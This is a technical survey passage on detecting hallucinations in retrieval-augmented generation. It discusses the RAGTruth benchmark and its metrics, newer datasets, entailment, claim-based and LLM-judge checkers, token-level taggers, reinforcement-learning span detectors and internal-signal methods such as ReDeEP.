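A detector that marks spans will rarely choose exactly the same words as a human annotator, so its score has to give credit for partial overlap. RAGTruth's official metric does this by computing precision, recall and F1 over characters. If annotators mark 20 characters, the detector marks 30, and 15 are in both, precision is 15/30 (50%), recall is 15/20 (75%), and F1 is 60%.

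The metric heavily penalizes differences in span boundaries, even when a detector finds the error. In the ultrasound example, the human span is 58 characters long. A detector that marked only "20 and 32 weeks" would have found the mistake, and a user would probably consider that a complete success. But it would have marked only 15 of the 58 characters, giving it a precision of 100%, a recall of 26% and an F1 of 41%.

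Flagging every word, however, gives a low word-level score. In the test responses to questions, Huang and Lane counted an average of 7 words marked as unsupported out of 132. Flagging every word would give perfect recall but a precision of about 5%, for an F1 of about 10%. Scored by response, flagging everything would give an F1 of 60% on the whole corpus.

Span scores also depend on how researchers average them. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on their labelled data as a detector and reported a span F1 of 58.2% on question answering. Huang and Lane tested the same detector on nearly the same responses and got 86.5%. They calculate F1 for each response and average the results, and a response without errors evidently counts as a perfect score if the detector marks nothing in it. Most answers in RAGTruth have no marked spans, so these easy cases raise the average a lot. In the question-answering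 part of the corpus, 71% of responses are clean, so a detector that never marked anything would score 71% by this method, but zero if the characters from all responses were pooled before calculating F1.

Researchers also use different parts of the corpus, so two "RAGTruth F1" scores may not be comparable. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) leaves out the Yelp overviews because their input isn't ordinary text, and *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) uses only the questions.

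### The first baselines

Niu and colleagues set aside 150 inputs per task, 2,700 responses in all, to test detectors, and trained their Llama-2-13B detector on the rest. They compared it with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which they prompted to list the hallucinated spans, and with two methods that judge only whole responses. SelfCheckGPT checks a response against three others that the same model wrote for the same input. LMvLM uses one language model to cross-examine another and find inconsistencies.

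| Detector | F1 by response | F1 by span |
|---|---|---|
| LMvLM with GPT-4-turbo | 49.4% | – |
| Prompted GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.9% | 12.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.8% | – |
| Prompted GPT-4-turbo | 63.4% | 28.3% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 78.7% | 52.7% |

These results are dated, but they explain why so many later detectors train on RAGTruth. A fairly small model trained for a single pass over the data beat the best general model of the day by a wide margin. GPT-4-turbo's main problem was false alarms. It caught 97.9% of the flawed responses, but more than half of the responses it flagged were fine. On the Yelp overviews, it caught every flawed response, but its precision was 64.3%, no better than expected from flagging every overview.

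The fine-tuned model found only 30.8% of the marked characters in summaries, and like the prompted models, it caught evident errors more reliably than subtle ones. It was still useful for choosing the more faithful of two responses.

Part of its lead probably came from learning this corpus's conventions. In Huang and Lane's tests, it easily beat GPT-5-mini, a much newer model, on RAGTruth's questions (86.5% against 60.3%), but scored lower on *FaithBench*, a set of summaries with different authors and annotators (32.3% against 38.7%). A model trained on RAGTruth has seen thousands of examples of where these annotators start and end a span, and that knowledge doesn't transfer well.

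### What has aged

The models are the most dated part of the corpus. Llama-2 and Mistral responses contain 93% of the marked spans, and GPT-4 responses contain only 3%. A detector trained on RAGTruth is therefore trained mostly on the mistakes of weak models.

Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, has some evidence that stronger models make different mistakes, not just fewer. Shen scored each answer in the question-answering part by how closely its sentences resembled the retrieved passages. For the Llama-2 models, hallucinated answers resembled the passages less than faithful ones did, as one would expect. For GPT-4, they resembled the passages more. One of its hallucinated answers, on how to clean under a laptop keyboard, got the highest possible score because its wording followed the passages so closely. GPT-4 hallucinated in only 42 answers, and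 Mistral-7B, a weak model, showed a slight reversal too, so I wouldn't rely on this much. If it holds for current models, though, detectors trained on RAGTruth have learned from errors that are easier to detect.

RAGTruth's inputs are also dated. Its contexts average 381 words and reach at most 1,749, while documents in FACTS Grounding run up to 32,000 tokens. Each question comes with three short passages, and none depends on earlier turns of a conversation. The questions cover everyday topics, so we can learn little from them about performance in law or medicine, where people may have more reason to check an answer.

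Researchers keep using the corpus anyway because it has few replacements. In June 2026, Furumai and colleagues wanted to test a detector word by word and knew of no other public RAG benchmark with human labels that were detailed enough. Their second dataset had only sentence-level labels from GPT-4o, so they had to treat every word of a flagged sentence as hallucinated.

Human labels also apply only to the responses that people labelled. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) studied whether models are less certain when they hallucinate. To use the labels, they ran the 2023 responses back through Mistral-7B and two of the Llama-2 models, instead of generating new ones, and recovered the probability that each model gave to each word.

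### Newer corpora

This kind of corpus takes more work to build as models improve. Annotators found 51 unsupported spans in GPT-4's 989 answers to questions. At that rate, they would have to read more than 19,000 answers to collect 1,000 spans, and each answer needs two readers.

One way to reduce the cost is to let a model do the labelling. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth with responses from Mistral-Nemo and two Qwen2.5 models, with spans marked by a larger Qwen2.5 model and an audit of 90 responses. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) introduces PsiloQA, a multilingual dataset that GPT-4o labelled for an estimated $535. In a sample, GPT-4o's spans overlapped with the combined human spans by 71.0%, measured as the characters that both marked divided by the characters that either marked. Three human annotators overlapped with one another by 76.8% on average. GPT-4o's labels are probably good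 enough for training data, but if they are used as a test set, a detector better than GPT-4o would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with them. PsiloQA's models also answered without seeing the context, so their errors may not resemble those of a RAG system.

Several human-labelled datasets are newer than RAGTruth, but most lack either spans or recent models. *FaithBench* (2024) has human-marked spans and a wider range of models than RAGTruth, with ten models summarising 75 passages each. Its labels separate unwanted hallucinations from benign and questionable ones. However, its models date from 2024 or earlier, and it covers only summaries. Ding and colleagues included GPT-5, but their annotators labelled whole sentences rather than spans.

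Chen and colleagues at Amazon also labelled sentences in their dataset, TRIVIA+. It has 3,224 items and contexts of up to 94,000 characters, compared with 2,800 for RAGTruth's questions. The responses come from Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model from 2024. To find more errors for the same effort, the researchers kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer. The responses are still natural, but because of this selection, the 35% hallucination rate doesn't measure how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use.

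PlaceboBench comes closest to an up-to-date RAGTruth. Blue Guardrails, a company that sells hallucination detection, made the benchmark and describes it in *Hallucination Detection Comparison*. It pairs 69 questions that healthcare professionals sent to drug information centres with official documents from the European Medicines Agency. Seven models answered each question, and people marked the unsupported spans in the 483 responses. Depending on the model, 24% to 65% of responses contained a hallucination. According to AI-Radar, a news site, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate and tended to invent clinical protocols or tests that weren't in the documents, while Kimi K2.5 did better. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6 with newer models.

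PlaceboBench is a far harder test than RAGTruth, so its results don't mean that the models of 2026 are less faithful than GPT-4, which had errors in only 4% of its answers to RAGTruth's questions. About 39% of PlaceboBench's responses have contexts longer than 55,000 characters, roughly twenty times the longest context among RAGTruth's questions. PlaceboBench's subject is also technical, and different annotators will have used different thresholds for what counts as an error.

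With 69 responses per model, a measured rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The gap between 24% and 65% is too large to be chance, but models ranked near each other could easily swap places. Another reason for caution is that Blue Guardrails sells a detector, and it reports 94.4% accuracy for its own and at most 62.3% for six others. Its detector may be that much better, but the gap could also arise if the annotators and the detector's developers shared the same idea of what counts as a hallucination.

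## Detectors that check each claim against the documents

The detectors in this section compare a response with its context and need no access to the model that wrote it. Some use a small classifier trained to recognise entailment. Some split the response into claims and report the share that the context supports. Others use a general language model to judge the response. Most recent tools combine these methods, so two tools that report "faithfulness" may compute quite different things.

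### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To check faithfulness, a developer supplies the context as the premise and the response as the hypothesis, and uses the probability of entailment as the score.

Early detectors barely beat guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed this to text length, because the classifiers had learned from pairs of single sentences but developers were giving them whole articles. In the paper's main example, the document doesn't support the last sentence of a three-sentence summary. A classifier given both full texts still assigned a 0.91 probability that the document entailed the summary.

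SummaC instead compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
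| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The method keeps the highest score in each column, because one supporting sentence is enough, and averages the three to get 0.67. Without the bad sentence, the summary would score 0.985. Using the lowest of the three scores instead of the average would give 0.04, which signals the error much more clearly but makes the result depend on one score from an imperfect classifier.

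Laban and colleagues also trained a version that replaces the maximum. It sorts each column's scores into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin from summaries with artificial errors. This version did best on their own collection of datasets, with a balanced accuracy of 74.4%. But on the later LLM-AggreFact collection, *MiniCheck* reports 62.1% for the trained version and 67.9% for the simple one, so the learned weights apparently didn't transfer.

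Many detectors now use the same procedure with chunks of several sentences. Faujdar and Kadvani measured what it adds by keeping the classifier fixed and changing only its input. Their documents had a median length of 3,458 characters. When the classifier saw only the first 800, its AUC on summaries was 0.567, close to guessing. The AUC rose to 0.629 with 1,600 characters but fell to 0.577 with 3,200, because most inputs then exceeded the classifier's configured length. Cutting the document into 800-character chunks, taking the best chunk for each summary sentence and averaging over sentences gave 0.683, but required about twenty times as many classifier calls. Using the minimum over sentences instead of the average gave 0.633.

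Taking the best chunk fails when no single chunk contains all the evidence. If George Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date were in different chunks, neither chunk would entail that he was 25. Each extra chunk also gives the classifier another chance to accept an unsupported claim. If it did so 1% of the time per chunk and its errors were independent, it would accept an unsupported claim about 39% of the time over 50 chunks (1 − 0.99^50).

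An answer's style can also mislead the classifiers. In Faujdar and Kadvani's tests, they wrongly flagged correct one-word answers such as "two", presumably because there was too little text to match. They also missed fluent fabrications, including a claim that the retailer Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama.

HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, is a widely used classifier from Vectara, a company that sells search and RAG software. It takes source passages and a response and returns a single consistency score. When Yu and colleagues tested the commercial version, they passed it the full context and the full answer in one call and counted answers scoring below 0.5, Vectara's recommended threshold, as hallucinated. Their example is a score of 0.32 for the answer about the free trial. The score is low enough to correctly reject the answer, but a customer-service manager would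 still have to find out which of the five claims were wrong, and whether the policy contradicts them or just doesn't mention them.

### MiniCheck's synthetic training data

A single sentence can contain several facts. One example in *MiniCheck* is a summary of a radio-style interview about flight delays. According to the summary, some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be outside their control, and experts disagree. This sentence contains four facts: the airlines' view of weather, their view of labour, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. Three of the four facts are correct, so a checker that goes by overall resemblance will probably accept the sentence.

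Existing entailment datasets had few such cases, so the researchers made their own, in two ways. The first starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together, like Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all of these sentences without drawing the conclusions. The passage supports the claim.
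4. The researchers remove one sentence from a pair and have GPT-4 write a new passage. If GPT-4 confirms that the remaining material no longer supports the fact, the new passage becomes an example of missing support.
5. They pair the passages with different combinations of the facts, so that the same claim is supported by one passage and unsupported by a very similar one.

Because the two passages differ by so little, a model can't learn the task from the topic or the general wording.

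The second method starts from a real document, whose prose is more natural. The researchers cut it into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in a sentence. They split each summary sentence into facts, delete the part's sentences one at a time, and relabel each fact after each deletion. They also check the summary sentence against the other two parts, which sometimes support it indirectly.

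The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, an entailment dataset, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong. They then trained several small models on this data. The best has 770 million parameters and came within a point of GPT-4, then a leading model, on LLM-AggreFact, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The small models are from 2024, and newer checkers have since scored higher than both the best of them and GPT-4.

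MiniCheck checks a sentence against each document separately and takes the highest score, which assumes that a single document is enough to support the sentence. The MiniCheck paper found no need to combine documents in the datasets it studied, but the assumption could easily fail when a RAG system answers from several passages.

### Splitting a response into claims

RAGAS, a popular open-source tool for evaluating RAG systems, uses a language model twice. As *Ragas* (2023) describes it, the first prompt asks the model to write one or more statements for each sentence of the answer. The second supplies the context and asks whether it supports each statement. Faithfulness is then

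F = |V| / |S|,

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the model judges supported.

The free-trial answer scores 0.4 because two of its five claims are supported. The formula weights all claims equally, so padding can raise the score. If the model added five correct but trivial claims from the policy, the score would rise to 0.7, but the customer would still believe that verification isn't required.

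The question the model is asked about each claim matters at least as much as the formula. If the model were asked which claims the context contradicts, the same answer would score 0.6, because nothing in the policy contradicts the claim about email support. DeepEval's metric is based on contradictions too, which is why answers written without any context scored 0.978 in the biomedical study described earlier.

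*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* recognises that this score is an artefact, but it defines faithfulness inconsistently. The methods section defines it as support for every claim and the results section as the absence of contradictions, so a reader who relied on the first definition would badly misread the scores. The study also concludes from the uniformly high scores with retrieval that its prompt suppresses hallucination. A metric that ignores baseless claims can't establish that, especially when GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. A separate score for how well answers addressed the question exposed the problem, falling from about 0.7 with retrieval to 0.287 without it.

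QAGS and FEQA, both from 2020, isolated individual facts by generating questions from a summary, answering them once from the summary and once from the document, and comparing the answers. Different dates in the two answers, for example, suggested an error in the summary. This approach depends on generating good questions, answering them accurately and recognising equivalent answers, and it misses any error that the questions don't cover. Newer detectors mostly check the claim directly.

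Splitting also works with an entailment classifier. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, have a small language model copy out the claims in a response. They divide the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives 31 overlapping views of it, from the whole text down to a few sentences. For a claim c, the score is

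score(c) = max P(entailment) − max P(contradiction),

where each maximum is taken over all 31 pieces. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the response. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the claim scores and flags the response if that is below 0.5.

The geometric mean is meant to stop good claims from hiding a bad one, which works in short responses but less well in longer ones. Two claims at 0.95 and one at 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.64 but a geometric mean of 0.26. With nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.65, and the response passes. A baseless claim typically scores close to zero because no part of the source supports or contradicts it. Whether the system catches it in a long response may therefore depend on whether noise in the classifier puts its score above or below zero.

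On a set of news summaries, the system caught at least 96% of the unfaithful ones, while the same classifier caught 52% when it read the whole article and summary at once. Precision dropped from 83% to between 58% and 64%, depending on which language model extracted the claims. Oukelmoun and colleagues point out that the system adds both splitting and chunking, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

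Claim-level scores seem to have an advantage when the severity of errors matters. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) added errors to correct answers in four stages. In an answer about American independence, first the day is wrong, then the year, and by the last stage the colonies are described as escaping Spanish rule. A RAGAS metric that splits answers into claims tracked the decline better than language models asked for an overall judgment. That metric compares an answer with a reference answer instead of the supplied documents, so the result may not carry over fully to faithfulness.

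### LLM judges

The simplest detector to build is a prompt that gives a general language model the context, the response and a definition of faithfulness, and asks for a verdict. The model can also return the faulty words and the evidence against them. Current models can read a long document in one go, so developers often don't need to split it up. They can change the standard of faithfulness just by changing the instruction.

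Changing that instruction can change the verdicts, so FACTS Grounding chose a prompt separately for each judge. The instruction also has to cover borderline cases that human annotators settle with guidelines, such as whether common knowledge needs support or whether an empty field in a restaurant's record means "no".

Small judges can perform very differently from one another even with the same prompt. Oukelmoun and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to reason step by step before giving a verdict on the same news summaries. F1 ranged from 0.321 with Llama 3.1 to 0.589 with Gemma 2. When the same models only extracted claims and the entailment classifier gave the verdicts, F1 stayed between 0.734 and 0.771. The models dated from 2024 and were compressed to run on a home graphics card, so the result mainly matters to people who need a cheap local checker.

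Another option is to train models specifically to check claims. *ThinknCheck* (2026) introduces small checkers that write a short rationale before the verdict, which improved their accuracy and gives reviewers an explanation to read.

### RT4CHART on the free-trial answer

RT4CHART, built by Yu and colleagues, splits the answer into claims, checks them against chunks of the context, and then checks them again against the whole context. A language model, GPT-4o mini by default, splits the answer and judges the claims.

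The splitter processes the answer one sentence at a time and must keep negations, quantities, dates and expressions of uncertainty. It doesn't receive the context, which might otherwise influence how it words the claims. For the free-trial answer, it produces the five claims discussed earlier.

The policy's four sentences cover, in order, which plan qualifies for the extension, who is eligible (including the verification rule), how long the trial lasts and how long the extension is. With two sentences per chunk and an overlap of one, there are three chunks. The judge labels every claim against every chunk:

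| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Merged | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users. | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required. | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days. | Not found | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
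| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension. | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support. | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Baseless |

To merge the chunk labels, the system marks a claim as contradicted if any chunk contradicts it. If none does, it marks the claim as entailed if at least one chunk supports it, and provisionally as "not found" otherwise.

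The claim about the extension shows why there is a second pass. Its evidence is in sentences 1, 2 and 4, and no chunk contains all three. In the second pass, the judge reads the whole policy, combines the three sentences and changes the label to entailed. The judge also rechecks the claim about email support against the whole policy, but still finds no evidence.

If a chunk supported or contradicted a claim, the judge also gets that chunk as a hint about where to look. It must still find the evidence again in the full context, because a nearby exception can reverse the conclusion drawn from the chunk alone.

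One contradicted or baseless claim is enough to fail the whole answer, so padding an answer with supported claims can't improve the verdict. But the checker also fails a faithful answer if it wrongly rejects a single claim.

Yu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, using two relabelled versions of RAGTruth's test data. These are the answer-level results on the smaller version, which has 408 responses:

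| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no splitting or chunks | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| Claims against chunks, no second pass | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| Full system | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |

They conclude that most of the gain comes from checking claims against chunks. That is plausible for locating errors, since span F1 rose from 0.081 with the single prompt to 0.404 with the full system. For deciding whether an answer is faithful, however, the table shows a larger gain from the second pass, which added 0.036 to F1. Splitting and chunking added 0.013, about as much as the score varied between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.014).

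On the larger version, with 2,675 responses, the second pass made no difference to the overall F1. It also may not often do the job it does in the free-trial example, because the default chunk is 25 sentences long and RAGTruth's contexts average 381 words. Many of them probably fit into one chunk, in which case the second pass processes the same text again.

Smaller chunks lowered F1, which was at most 0.777 with 15 sentences per chunk and at least 0.830 with 25 or 35. Nearly all of the loss was in precision. The merging rule is a likely reason, because it can label a correct claim a contradiction when one chunk lacks the relevant qualification. Extracting claims from the whole answer at once, instead of sentence by sentence, barely changed the overall F1 (0.839 against 0.844).

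The choice of judge mattered more than most of these settings. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger open-weight model, raised F1 from 0.776 to 0.887 on the smaller dataset and lowered it from 0.845 to 0.795 on the larger one. Yu and colleagues call the performance broadly stable, but these changes seem too large for that description. GLM-4.7 caught nearly every flawed answer on both datasets, but about a third of its flags on the larger one were false alarms.

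Checking an answer with GPT-4o mini costs about one cent. The system tends to miss cases where the source is tentative but the answer is definite, and it raises false alarms when the context repeats or contradicts itself.

### The strongest checkers of 2026

In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability and don't generate text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that by mid-November, such models from Bespoke Labs, Cloudflare, Perplexity, TypeSafe and Liquid AI held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard.

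GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, combines two decision models with a general language model and performs about as well as the best single model. It breaks a claim into parts and asks more than one model a closed question about each part. It starts at even odds that the claim is supported, and each answer shifts the odds by a limited amount. Evidence against the claim counts only if two models agree on it. GauntletScore skips the slower general model when both decision models confidently find the claim supported. This happened for 20% of the 29,320 test claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct.

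Some detectors check units smaller than claims. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) check each name, number and noun phrase. They compare its spelling, meaning and numerical values with the best-matching passage, then test whether the match still holds after small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence. Such checks can miss a correct number in the wrong place, like the 20 to 32 weeks in RAGTruth's ultrasound example. Number checks can also reject supported claims. GauntletScore's rule for comparing the numbers in a claim with those in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

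### Does splitting into claims help?

*MiniCheck* has the most direct test of whether splitting sentences into facts improves checking. The researchers split the sentences in LLM-AggreFact into facts, usually two to four each, and accepted a sentence only if every fact passed. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4. Six other checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. The researchers advised against splitting because it required two to four times as many checks.

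Splitting can also change a claim's meaning. If a splitter turns "verified new users can get one extension" into "users can get one extension", it introduces an error that wasn't in the answer. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this as a conflict between isolating facts and keeping the context that gives them their meaning. But leaving compound claims whole can also cause errors. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that such claims often passed when the evidence supported only some of their parts.

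Whether splitting a claim into parts helps also depends on the evidence supplied with each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on fact-checking datasets. On one of them, splitting raised F1 by about 6 points when each part came with its own matching evidence. When each part came with the same evidence as the original claim, that gain almost disappeared, and on another dataset F1 fell by nearly 7 points. A faithfulness checker that gives the judge the whole context for every claim also uses the same evidence for every part.

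The favourable results mostly come from splitting something longer than a sentence. GauntletScore's largest advantage was on news articles paired with summaries of several sentences, where it caught 33 of 57 unfaithful summaries and the better of its two decision models caught 21 alone. It got 15 of these items right that the decision model got wrong, and in eight of them the difference was that it read the summary one sentence at a time. On sentences from Wikipedia, its strictness was costly. It accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the decision model, and many of the rejected ones were fair paraphrases or lacked only a trivial detail. (AI agents, not people, read the errors for this analysis.)

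Checking sentence by sentence therefore looks worthwhile, at least with small models, but the case for splitting sentences further is weak. Strong models may not even need the summary split into sentences to reach a verdict. On a sample of the same news summaries, GauntletScore's general model read each summary whole and got a balanced accuracy of 75.0%, against 77.1% for the full system, a gap that Hobbs and Hinson consider within the noise. However, a single verdict on a whole summary doesn't show where the error is, which an editor needs to know to fix it.

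## Detectors that mark words or read the model's internal signals

A claim checker can show an editor which claim is unsupported, but it usually has to split the answer into claims and check each one. Some detectors instead mark the unsupported words in a single pass. Others examine a language model's internal signals, rather than the text of its answer, for signs that it did not use the supplied documents.

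### Tagging each token

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, treat detection as a labelling task for tokens. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It joins the context, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. An encoder reads the sequence. An encoder is a language model that doesn't write text. It produces a list of numbers for each token, which reflects the token's meaning given everything around it.
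3. A final layer converts the numbers for each answer token into a probability that the token is unsupported.
4. The detector flags tokens with a probability above 0.5 and merges neighbouring flagged tokens into a span.

The training data is RAGTruth. During training, the detector's predictions count only for the answer tokens, because nobody labelled the context or the question.

In one RAGTruth example, a passage explains that the third quartile splits off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data, but the answer has "highest 75%". Both terms are in the passage, so the detector has to detect that the combination is wrong. If "highest" and "75%" each get a probability above 0.5, they form a single span, the one the annotators marked.

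The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters and checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. On RAGTruth, it reached an F1 of 79.2% by response and 58.9% by span. It beat the Llama-2-13B detector that Niu and colleagues trained on the same corpus by 0.5 and 6.2 points, although that detector is about 30 times larger. LettuceDetect did worst on summaries, where it found only 35% of the marked characters. It also gives no reasons, so a reader who sees "highest 75%" highlighted still has to find the relevant passage.

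### Rewarding a model for the right spans

*Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model finds errors better if it reasons first. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, checked each response many times. Reasoning didn't help when only one attempt counted, but it helped a lot when the best of many did. The model could evidently find the errors, but not reliably. Reinforcement learning is suitable here because it makes a model's better attempts more frequent.

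Their method, RL4HS, rewards each attempt with its span F1 against the human marks. If the response has no marked errors, an attempt earns 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything. The model makes a group of attempts at each response, and training uses the advantage of each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

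This reward encourages the model to report no errors. An empty list earns the full reward on a response without errors, but on a flawed response the model has to mark the right words, and small differences in the boundaries greatly reduce the reward. The model therefore marked less and less during training, and its recall fell while its precision stayed high.

Lowering the reward for a correct empty list doesn't fix this. Suppose four attempts at a clean response receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a correct empty list received 0.5 instead, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.25, and the advantages would stay the same. Su and colleagues instead halve the advantages for clean responses. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised recall from 47.3% to 51.2% and lowered precision from 64.9%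 to 62.9%. F1 rose from 54.2% to 55.9%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the same corpus without reasoning.

The reasoning is less impressive than the scores. In the paper's example, an overview of a restaurant mentions catering services, which the restaurant's record doesn't include. The untrained model missed the error, and the trained one marked "catering services". The trained model mostly wrote that the catering claim "seems inconsistent" and might be a typo, without identifying which field was missing from the record. Su and colleagues still call its reasoning "genuine, faithful, and semantically grounded".

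Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, put several of these detectors in one table of span scores on RAGTruth:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% |
| o3, prompted | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | 60.5% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| LettuceDetect, 0.4 billion parameters | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| SOPO, 4 billion parameters | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% |

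LettuceDetect matches a reasoning model 35 times its size, so the case for reasoning is weaker than the comparison with GPT-5 and o3 suggests. Those two general models, both since superseded, found more of the marked text than any trained detector, but they also marked a lot of text that the annotators had not. Neither had been trained on what RAGTruth's annotators count as an error. RL4HS was no longer far ahead of GPT-5 when Su and colleagues trained it on two of RAGTruth's tasks and tested it on the third. They described the two models as competitive in that test.

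SOPO addresses another weakness of the reward. A low score doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong claim or just the wrong boundary, so during training a larger model comments on failed attempts and asks a guiding question without revealing the answer. This raised F1 to 63.3%, compared with 60.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 60.4% for the class-aware correction from RL4HS. On four other benchmarks, SOPO beat ordinary reinforcement learning on average but had mixed results against the class-aware version.

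### Code and tool output

Coding assistants work from source files, test results and command output, and a single wrong method name can break a program. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of material. It has 74,285 new examples based on code, developer tool output, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages, and about half contain errors.

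Kovács and colleagues inserted the errors into correct answers. For code, the correct answer is the real fix for a reported bug. A language model proposes a small change as a pair of strings, the original and its replacement. A program then makes the substitution, so the exact location of the wrong characters is known. In `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for instance, only the invented method name `set_active_device` is labeled.

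About half of the attempted code changes failed the automatic checks. The program rejected a change if it covered too much of the answer, if the original string occurred more than once, or if the "invented" name was already in the evidence. It also added the definitions of functions that the correct answer used, because without them a checker couldn't tell a real function from a made-up one. The researchers then reviewed every code example in the test set, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagging likely problems, and kept 2,015 of 2,038.

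These are the span scores on the code examples:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect from 2025, trained on prose | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, prompted | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| New encoder, 0.3 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| New text-generating detector, 2 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

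The prompted judges mostly failed by flagging correct code. A bug fix has to contain lines that aren't in the repository yet, and the judges treated those lines as unsupported instead of checking whether they followed from the request and the existing code. Telling them about the task barely helped. LettuceDetect presumably made the same mistake, because it was trained on prose answers that mostly restate their sources. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model, which judges whole answers, caught every flawed one, but its precision was 50%, the same as if it had rejected every answer.

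The new detectors had an advantage because they were trained on errors from the same process that produced the test errors. Some of the gap between 0.22 and 0.60 may come from learning how a particular model writes mistakes. The 2-billion-parameter detector scored 0.87 on software documentation and 0.82 on Wikipedia pages, but only 0.57 on RAGTruth, whose naturally occurring errors are harder to find. The original LettuceDetect scored about the same on RAGTruth, so training on code did little harm to the new detector's performance on prose.

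### Did the model use its documents?

Detectors that read internal signals are based on the idea that a model hallucinates when it relies too little on the context and too much on its parametric knowledge. They estimate both kinds of reliance from the computations that produce each token.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, based their measurements on two components that are present in every layer of a standard language model. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including the context. Feed-forward networks seem to hold much of what the model learned in training. Both add their output to a running internal state, from which the last layer predicts the next token. ReDeEP computes two scores for each token of the response:

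- **The external context score.** For one attention head, take the 10% of context tokens that it attends to most and average their final internal states. The score is the cosine similarity between that average and the state of the current token.
- **The parametric knowledge score.** For one feed-forward network, convert the running state into a prediction of the next token, once before the network acts and once after. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, a measure of how much they differ.

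ReDeEP then combines them as

H = α ΣP − β ΣE,

where P is the parametric score summed over selected layers, E is the context score summed over selected heads, and α and β are positive weights. Averaging H over the response gives its hallucination score.

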